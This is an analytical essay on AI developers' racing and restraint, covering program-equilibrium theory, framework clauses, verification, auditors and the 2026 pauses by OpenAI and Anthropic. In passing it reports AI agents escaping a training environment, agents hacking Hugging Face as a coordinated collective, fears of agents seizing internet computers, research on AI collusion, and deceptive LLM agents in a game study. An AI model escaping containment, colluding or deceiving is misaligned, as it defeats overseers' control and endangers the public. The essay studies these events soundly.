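Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, which says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.

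For developers A and B, the argument goes like this:

1. If there is a proof that A restrains, B's program finds it and restrains.
2. If there is a proof that B restrains, A's program finds it and restrains.
3. A proof that both restrain would also prove each half separately. So if such a proof exists, both programs restrain.
4. The system of proof can establish step 3 from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both restrain.
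5. Both programs find this proof and restrain.

FairBot never restrains itself while its rival races, as long as its proof system is sound. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, so trivial differences in code, such as a changed comma, don't prevent cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues faulted FairBot for cooperating even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Their improved version, PrudentBot, also requires proof, before cooperating, that its rival would defect against a program that always defects. A developer following PrudentBot's rule would therefore race against one that had promised to stop unconditionally. Racing alone would raise its payoff from 4 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma but lower it from 4 to 3 in the assurance game.

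### Wording that backfires

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study FairBot's rule with a limit on the length of the proofs a program can search. They compare two rules:

- **Strict:** defect unless you can prove that the rival will cooperate.
- **Lenient:** cooperate unless you can prove that the rival will defect.

If the limit is high enough, two strict programs cooperate and two lenient programs defect, even though the lenient rule sounds more likely to lead to cooperation. Both results follow from Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both lenient programs defect, both would find it and defect, and by the theorem this implies that such a proof exists. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two strict programs would do, around 95% wrongly expected the search for a proof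 to fail.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when a strict program meets a lenient one, the strict program defects and the lenient one cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer with the strict rule then gets a payoff of 5 and the developer with the lenient rule gets 0.

OpenAI's loosening clause resembles the lenient rule, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards high unless it confirms that a rival is less careful. Anthropic's matching clause resembles the strict one. Yet OpenAI's clause did better in the worked example, mainly because it responds to a system a rival already has, while these programs respond to predictions. A prediction that everyone will race can make itself true, but it can't affect whether a rival already has a poorly protected system. Forecasts of a rival's conduct should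 therefore never trigger a loosening clause.

Even specialists can misjudge these rules. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its rival's defection. As an easy exercise, they asked how it behaves toward a rival that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the program defects against every rival if it searches long enough for a proof. In formal logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" counts as true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof that the program will defect would therefore also prove its condition for defecting, and so make it defect. By Löb's theorem, this implies that it does defect.

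Lawyers wouldn't read "if" that way, so a framework probably wouldn't fail for this exact reason. But the clause "we will race only if our restraint would lead our rival to race" sounds reasonable, even though its formal version never produces restraint.

Critch and colleagues suggest that two companies could use the strict rule by each adopting a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. Their representatives would inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would contain no penalty, but each company's own policy would make it come true. Companies with lenient policies should switch to strict ones before allowing inspections, because learning more about each other could otherwise lead both to expect defection.

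### A small chance of unconditional restraint

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) offers a simpler fix. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies what the rival does.

Suppose ε is 5% and both developers use this program. A's program will usually simulate B's, which will usually simulate A's, and so on, but each program in the chain has a 5% chance of restraining without running a simulation. On average the chain contains 20 programs, and the chance that it continues past 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chain can end only with a program that restrains. Each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so A restrains too. The same applies to B, so both developers restrain every time, even though each has only a 5% chance of doing so unconditionally.

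A developer that always races gains little against this program. It gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the program restrains outright and 2 in the rest, for an average of 2.15. If the program restrains outright with probability ε, the racer averages 2 + 3ε, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint as long as ε is below 2/3. The program averages 1.9 against a constant racer, only 0.1 less than it would get by racing.

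Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The program simulates the earlier rounds, so the strategy works in a game played only once. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds that simulation works on programs too opaque to prove things about, such as large neural networks.

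With three or more players, the simulations can multiply without end. With three, each program simulates two rivals, so at an ε of 5% each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and ten levels down there would be about 600. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence sets the number of imaginary rounds, and each program simulates the others only at earlier rounds, so they all reach the opening round together.

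### The same idea as a framework clause

A developer could replace the small chance of unconditional restraint with a fixed first period:

> "When our model reaches the shared capability threshold, we will wait 60 days, whatever our rivals do. After that, until we have a strong safety argument, we will wait through each 30-day period if no rival raced in the previous one."

If every developer adopted this clause, each would start by waiting, see that nobody was racing, and keep waiting. In the close race from the worked example, all three developers would wait the full year for their safety arguments, as they would under unconditional promises. A matching clause that didn't require waiting in the first period would allow the same result but wouldn't bring it about.

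If B raced regardless, A could resume after 60 days. At 2 points a month, A would lose about 4 points of progress, compared with 24 under an unconditional promise to stop for a year. That is still a real loss, because a developer has to stop actual work, whereas most of the unconditional restraint in Oesterheld's program happens in simulation.

A less demanding version would use a rule of interpretation: "If our duty depends on what a rival will do, and its duty depends on what we will do, we will assume that it will show restraint unless it is already racing." This would end the circularity without a compulsory delay, but it helps only when the rival's framework responds to restraint, since otherwise the two duties are not circular.

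Under either version, one developer's mistake can spread to the rest, as it can under a matching clause. Oesterheld's program has a new chance to restrain at every level of the simulation, so a closer translation of it would repeat the 60 days, perhaps once a year on a date that all developers share. The shared date would then serve roughly the same purpose as the shared random numbers in Cooper and colleagues' programs.

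### Language models that read one another's programs

Until recently, this work was almost entirely theoretical. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. The models predicted whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

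The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. If two developers each relied on a reader that was right 88% of the time, and the readers' errors were independent, both readers would be right about 77% of the time. Newer models would probably do better.

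Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each of ten runs had ten stages. At each stage after the first, an agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one, and the new programs played ten rounds. Some agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff. Others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive when it helped.

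The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage, and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved toward simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to what the opponent has done. The agents still adapted to each other's programs between stages, and another language model classified only 9.9% of their later strategic responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. Developers might likewise pay less attention to one another's frameworks once they have a record of one another's conduct.

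Readable code didn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at the other's expense, the pure payoff maximizers always took over. These results come from two-player games and a single model, whose training data probably included many examples of tit for tat.

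In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a player's program in response to its partner's code, using the resulting payoffs and software tests as feedback. The method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which players gather food together. This result is encouraging for developers that already want the same outcome, but less informative about those that would gain by racing alone.

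### Where frameworks differ from programs

A program does what its text says, but a framework needs people to carry it out. Barasz and colleagues wrote that governments and corporations may resemble the programs in the paper more closely than individual people do, but that applying the results to such institutions would not be straightforward.

Ordinary language is one obstacle, because a rival can't prove what a company will do from a promise that it "may" shut down a system or that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Under a strict clause, vague promises from one developer would leave the others free to race. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this strictness, since programs that reward only cooperation they can verify give others a reason to be clear. A strict clause would therefore work against the incentive that California's SB 53 gives lawyers to prefer vague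 wording.

Developers can also amend their frameworks, or quietly ignore them. Duclaux and colleagues call a change in a player's behavior that doesn't change what its rival sees an "undetectable deviation". They proved that if both players can always deviate this way, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, even though the players can read each other's programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players race. An amendment announced well in advance doesn't cause this problem, because rivals can respond before it takes effect. But a developer that acts first and publishes its new framework 30 days later can deviate undetected for those 30 days.

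Rivals don't necessarily need to see everything about each other to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma between eight kinds of program that had only partial information about each other. They were studying how to keep AI systems from colluding, but the game is the same. They measured transparency as the share of a player's uncertainty about its rival's program that this information removed. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its rival being one it was built to cooperate with.

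| Confidence a program required | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

These figures are for information about how programs behave. When programs instead had information about the similarity of their code, the transparency needed at 50% confidence was only 7%. At 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 47%, but every simulated population ended up cooperating when it was 48%. This sharp cutoff depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, though full cooperation at high transparency does not.

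The percentages apply to eight small programs and don't show how much an AI company should disclose. But they suggest that the standard of proof in a clause matters a great deal. Anthropic's matching clause requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so rivals would have to reveal much more to meet that standard than to meet one of reasonable likelihood.

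## Showing rivals that the condition is met

A developer can read a rival's promises in its framework, but it needs other evidence to know whether the rival is keeping them. Anthropic's matching clause depends on rivals' safety arguments, OpenAI's loosening clause depends on rivals' safeguards, and signers of an assurance contract would need to know that the others had stopped. If developers can't observe these things, such clauses may never take effect, or may take effect by mistake.

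### What rivals need to know and what developers publish

A developer needs to know how capable its rivals' best models are, including unreleased ones, how good their safeguards are, and whether any pauses they have announced are real. Anthropic's rules for its risk reports are a good test of how much a company might make public.

| What rivals need to know | What Anthropic has promised to publish | What it can still keep private |
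|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results for released models, and for internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | Models still in training, and internal models that it doesn't consider significantly riskier |
| Safeguards | The safeguards on each of those models and how well they work | Details it redacts for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons |
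| Whether a pause is real | No regular account of its training runs | What its chips are doing |

The published information is also somewhat out of date. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each describes the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analyzed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

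A pause is especially hard to verify. A developer that has stopped training and one that is training in secret look the same from outside, since neither releases anything. To tell them apart, a rival would need to know how the developer is using its computing power. But information about computing power and training is among the material Anthropic keeps private as commercially sensitive, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A common measure of progress, which OpenAI has proposed, would help rivals compare capabilities but wouldn't expose a hidden training run. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can break down if developers can hide their progress for long enough.

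### Strong evidence about every rival

Suppose a developer has five rivals that can all make strong safety arguments, and it has a 90% chance of recognizing each one as safe, independently of the others. The chance that it recognizes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% of the time, a matching clause like Anthropic's would impose no duty, even though every rival had met the condition. To recognize all five 90% of the time, the developer would need about a 98% chance of recognizing each.

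The phrase "strong evidence" has a similar problem. A developer that is 90% sure that each of five rivals is safe might fairly say it has strong evidence about each. But if its doubts are independent, it is only 59% sure that all five are safe, which few people would call strong evidence. Anthropic doesn't give a number, so two developers with the same clause and the same information could disagree about whether the clause binds them.

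### What to do when in doubt

A clause also has to specify what a developer does when the evidence is unclear. A developer with Anthropic's matching clause may then race, while one with OpenAI's loosening clause must keep its safeguards high.

Suppose that the evidence about a safe rival is correct 90% of the time, unclear 9% of the time, and wrong 1% of the time. For an unsafe rival, it is correct 60% of the time, unclear 35%, and wrong 5%. The table gives the chance that a developer with five rivals holds back, assuming it races whenever its clause allows.

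| The rivals | It races unless it confirms that all five are safe | It restrains unless it confirms that one is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| All five are safe | 59% | 95% |
| One is unsafe | 3% | 38% |

The first default causes a lot of needless racing, while the second often leaves a developer waiting while a rival races. In the assurance game, a developer loses 1 point if it races when everyone else shows restraint, and 2 points if it shows restraint when a rival races. If these are the only two situations, restraint is the better default when the developer thinks there is at least a 66% chance that all five rivals are safe. If its needless racing would make the others race too, it would lose 2 points instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 49%.

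However, if developers hold back whenever they are unsure whether a rival is racing, they reward secrecy, because a rival that hides its work can race while they wait. A clause could deal with this by limiting the wait to 60 days, after which a rival that hadn't let inspectors in would count as racing.

### Punishing a breach that may not have happened

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modeled companies that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. The companies can see the market price but not one another's output, so they can't tell whether a low price means that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. They use a trigger strategy, in which they cooperate until the price falls below a set level, compete for a fixed time, and then go back to cooperating.

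Two developers in the prisoner's dilemma could do the same. Suppose that each quarter they choose between restraint and racing, and an inspector then reports whether there are signs of cheating. The inspector raises an alarm 60% of the time when one developer has secretly raced and 10% of the time when neither has.

If the developers never respond to alarms, each can get 5 instead of 4 by cheating. If they respond by racing forever, restraint lasts only ten quarters on average before a false alarm ends it, even though nobody has cheated.

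They could instead race for a fixed time after each alarm, but one quarter isn't quite long enough. They would show restraint for ten quarters on average and race for one, for an average payoff of (10 × 4 + 2)/11, or 3.82. A developer therefore loses 1.82 from each alarm, the difference between this average and the 2 it gets while both race. Cheating makes an alarm 50 percentage points more likely, so a developer that cheats gains 1 and loses 0.91 on average. If they race for two quarters, the expected loss rises to 1.67 and cheating leaves a developer worse off.

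The two developers then spend two of every twelve quarters racing in response to false alarms. Both know that every alarm is false, because neither gains by cheating. But they have to respond anyway, because if they didn't, each would gain by cheating.

Adding a second inspector helps a great deal. Suppose the developers race only if two inspectors, whose errors are independent, both raise an alarm. The chance of a false alarm falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of catching a cheat falls from 60% to 36%. Racing for two quarters after an alarm is still enough to deter cheating, but the developers now race in only about 2% of quarters.

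Needless breakdowns in cooperation are probably worse in AI than in a cartel, because companies can return to their old prices after a price war but developers can't unlearn what they discovered while racing. It would be safer to respond to a suspected breach with an immediate inspection, and to race only if the inspectors confirm the breach or the suspected developer refuses to let them in.

### Outside reviewers and evaluators

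By December 2026, developers had begun trying several ways to give outsiders better evidence. One is external review, in which an independent organization reads a developer's private risk report and publishes its opinion. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft but had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. A determined developer could probably have gamed the review.

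Anthropic has since made external review compulsory, but only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and should publish their comments within 30 days, so those comments can come after Anthropic has decided to continue. They may criticize the company, including its redactions, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

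Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can observe models during training, follow decisions about development and speak directly to staff. They could therefore check whether the company has really paused, which readers of a risk report can't do.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to this step and named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. By mid-October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic and could use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with several other organizations.

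METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, was an early result. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain. Rivals could therefore read the conclusions of people who had seen the evidence, but they couldn't check the reasoning.

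*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also expanding its work with outside evaluators, though there were doubts about the state of the science. Giving evaluators access won't help much if the available tests can't establish that a model is safe.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to have internal controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI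 Safety* (2026) reports that federal legislation might follow.

On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until January 31, 2027, so auditors might start work before anyone had settled what they should check.

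These audits would help with a matching clause only if the auditors judged the strength of a company's safety argument and could share that judgment with its rivals. A company can have well-run internal controls and still lack safeguards that would contain a dangerous model. No Chinese developer signed the accord, so Anthropic would need some other source of evidence if DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud came close to building a highly capable model.

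### How much time there is to respond

Detecting a breach does little good if rivals learn of it too late to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models a pause between two rival countries, also works out how much monitoring the pause needs. Each country can keep to the agreement or secretly advance. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
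|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from simple assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If neither breaks away, each gets half the control, worth 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that breaks away while its rival keeps pausing gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

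If inspectors catch a country cheating in time, the other country restarts its program and both get 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as for complying.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret, so inspectors have that long to detect the attempt. Enough monitoring to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still well above the 1.0 from an open race. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up sooner. Detecting it in time requires more intensive monitoring, which lowers the payoffs further.

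| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The payoff falls below 1.0 after 18.9 months, the limit given earlier, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. From then on, the countries would rather race than pay for monitoring.

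The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If a country needs a month to restart its program after detecting a breach, the limit falls to month 14.8. If computing power doubles every three months, it falls to month 10.9. Verified safety research extends the limit because it makes continued cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. If the follower does as much safety research as the leader during the pause, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

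By this measure, periodic risk reports are too slow. If a developer publishes a report every six months and each covers events up to 30 days before publication, a breach that begins just after one report's cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. Even if the developer reports the breach honestly, that delay is longer than the 6.9 months at which Gan's agreement fails.

Gan's standard is also meant to deter cheating rather than prevent it. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. An agreement with a 32% chance of detection therefore works only if the governments understand their own interests and act on them.

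The threat to restart has to be believable too. In the main example, a country that detects a breach gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. When Gan raises the chance of catastrophe to 80% if both countries race, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

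Gan assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they sometimes did, as in the cartel model, more intensive monitoring might also cause more needless breakdowns.

### Whether the auditors are independent

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf expects evaluators who earn much less than the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company, and those who earn as much to depend on the same funders. Karpf thinks the arrangement is closer to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

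SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

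Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation work, and Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, but says neither exists yet.

Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address part of this criticism. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers can't have family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic employees. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. But the rules don't exclude friendships, shared offices or the hope of a future job.

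An evaluator also doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough. An evaluator with some conflicts of interest might still provide that, because hiding a large training run from people inside the company would require many employees to keep quiet. This argument fails if the company can remove the evaluators or censor what they find. Rivals could address removal by treating it as a breach in their own frameworks. A legal requirement would be stronger. The legislation Amodei proposed in November includes embedded evaluators, and it would meet Karpf's main objection if it passed with real penalties.

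### Keeping secrets from rivals

Evidence that reassures rivals may also help them. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because explaining how a company doubled its pace of research could speed up the race that the clauses are supposed to slow. The problem is an old one in arms control. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

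The usual reply is that rivals need only the evaluator's verdict. To apply a matching clause, Anthropic has to know whether OpenAI can make a strong safety argument, but not how OpenAI trains its models. METR's assessment suggests this can work at least partly, because Anthropic's redactions didn't prevent METR from publishing its main conclusions.

Having the same evaluator judge every developer would help, since they would all face one standard. If that evaluator had a 90% chance of applying the right standard, it would clear all five safe rivals 90% of the time, instead of the 59% calculated earlier. But if it was too lenient, it could clear five unsafe developers at once. It would also hold the secrets of five competitors, who might not trust it with them.

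A verdict alone can also hide how close the judgment was. For example, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and a rival would want to know that before delaying its own work. Evaluators could publish the probability that a developer's safety argument is sound, along with the date of the evidence behind it. Developers could then set a required probability in their clauses and apply it without seeing one another's secrets.

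## How developers could move from racing to restraint

When joint racing and joint restraint are both equilibria, no developer that is already racing has a reason to stop alone. Something has to change what each expects the others to do, which could be statements that require no sacrifice, a first move that requires one, or a rule that everyone adopts together. Anthropic and OpenAI tried versions of all three in late 2026.

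### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose developer A announces that it will show restraint. In the assurance game, developer B should also show restraint if it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that A will follow through. If B holds back, A does best by keeping its word, because its payoff is 4 from joint restraint and only 3 from racing alone.

But A wants B to hold back even if A plans to race. A then gets 3 if B holds back and 2 if B races too, so it would make the same announcement whether it planned to race or hold back. The economist Robert Aumann made this point about a similar game in 1990.

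How much B learns from the announcement therefore depends on how often racers bluff. Suppose B starts out 50% confident that A plans to restrain itself. A developer that plans to restrain itself always says so, and one that plans to race falsely claims the same with probability *q*. After the announcement, B's confidence in A is 1/(1 + *q*), which is above 2/3 only if *q* is below one half. The announcement alone is enough if B thinks most racers would be too honest, or too worried about their reputations, to bluff.

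In the prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't help even if B believes A, because B still does better by racing.

### A costly first move

In the assurance game, A can use a sacrifice to convince B that it will restrain, even if B wouldn't believe a promise. A can always get at least 2 by racing. Suppose it first gives up 1.5, perhaps by delaying a training run. If it then races, it ends up with at most 1.5, which is less than it would have got by racing from the start. The sacrifice makes sense only if A plans to restrain and expects B to do the same, which would leave A with 2.5. B can work this out and should restrain too. The sacrifice has to be greater than 1, because otherwise A could make it, race, and still end up with 2 or more. It also has to be less than 2, because otherwise A would do no better than by racing, even if both restrained.

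Developer A can't prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice in a one-time prisoner's dilemma. If A plans to race, tricking B into holding back raises A's payoff from 2 to 5, so A would sacrifice up to 3 to do it. If A is sincere, moving to joint restraint raises its payoff by only 2. Any sacrifice large enough to deter a racer would therefore also deter a sincere developer. Even if A convinced B that it was sincere, B would still race.

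If the developers choose again every quarter, A may still want to try restraint. A loses 2 points if it holds back for one quarter while B races. If B then matches A, and both keep restraining for eight more quarters, A gains 2 points in each. Trying is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will match it. B has a reason to match A only if it expects A to resume racing otherwise.

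Which developer goes first may also matter. Amodei argues that the leading company can pull others toward better safety practices more strongly, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy leads rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. A company that values its influence as the leader also has a reason not to hold back so long that it loses the lead.

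### A joint rule

Under a joint rule, such as the assurance contract described earlier, no developer has to restrain itself first. In the assurance game the rule only has to be clear, because no developer gains by breaking it while the others comply. If A thinks the limit is a capability score of 100 and B thinks it is 110, A could stop while B keeps going, and A would get a payoff of 0 even though both meant to comply.

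In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule also needs a penalty. A developer gains 1 by racing while the other shows restraint, so if inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 2.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was offering to restrain itself first in June 2026. Anthropic called for an agreement among several well-resourced companies, with rules on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A day earlier, OpenAI had said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development and asking the US government to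 support an international effort to build them, according to Fortune (2026).

Over the next five months, the two companies did much more than this.

| Move | Did it depend on rivals? | What it cost | Could rivals see it? | Did anyone match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | No | Two weeks of some training and a longer hold on its largest run | Only by trusting the announcement | Anthropic had paused some training for its own reasons |
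| Amodei's September call | Evaluators: no. Slowing down: yes | Evaluators gained inside access | Yes | Six companies later agreed to hire outside auditors |
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Under two weeks of training and testing its best models | Only by trusting the announcement | No announced match |
| OpenAI's release of its progress data | No | Rivals learned where it stood | Yes | Anthropic, 12 days later |
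| Anthropic's November delay | No | At least six weeks on its next model | Only by trusting the announcement, unless evaluators confirmed it | No announced match by early December |
| OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | Yes | Nothing until someone sets a limit | The text, yes | Anthropic offered to work on shared measures |

### OpenAI's two pauses

In the first pause, announced on August 18 after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In this later stage of training, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also expected staff to pause any training activity that its new monitors flagged unless staff could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

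These measures were expensive and came at a bad time for OpenAI. The company didn't plan to bill customers for the extra monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's revenue had grown to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, but Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion, according to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth.

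Even so, rivals had little evidence by which to judge the pause. Some of the paused work had already resumed when OpenAI made its announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to launch new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, so rivals couldn't have detected it from the company's products. Liu also reports that some online commenters thought the pause might be marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" could become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run.

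Anthropic responded at the time that it didn't need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following incidents it had reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). So the two companies were probably holding back at about the same time without either being able to rely on the other, since restraint can't affect what a rival does until the rival learns about it.

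OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, gives the dates as September 20 to October 1. OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

Both pauses followed evidence that OpenAI's own systems were dangerous. A company whose managers fear their own model would probably stop whatever its rivals did, so the pauses are weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond if a rival held back.

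### Amodei's September call and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together like a "fanatically devoted collective", and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take control of computers across the internet. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could now study alignment problems in real systems.

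The essay combined a commitment that burdened Anthropic with proposals that didn't bind it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever other developers did. But Amodei didn't offer at that point to slow down alone. The limits on the pace of progress were part of a second step that required the whole industry, and a third step called for coordination with authoritarian governments.

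OpenAI's replies were friendly but conditional. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October he took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and it predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every developer to agree. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined.

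If these executives were all sincere, their companies were in something like the assurance game and wanted to stop together. But a developer in the prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, since it would want its rivals to prepare for a pause. The statements also didn't settle who would stop, when, or at what capability level.

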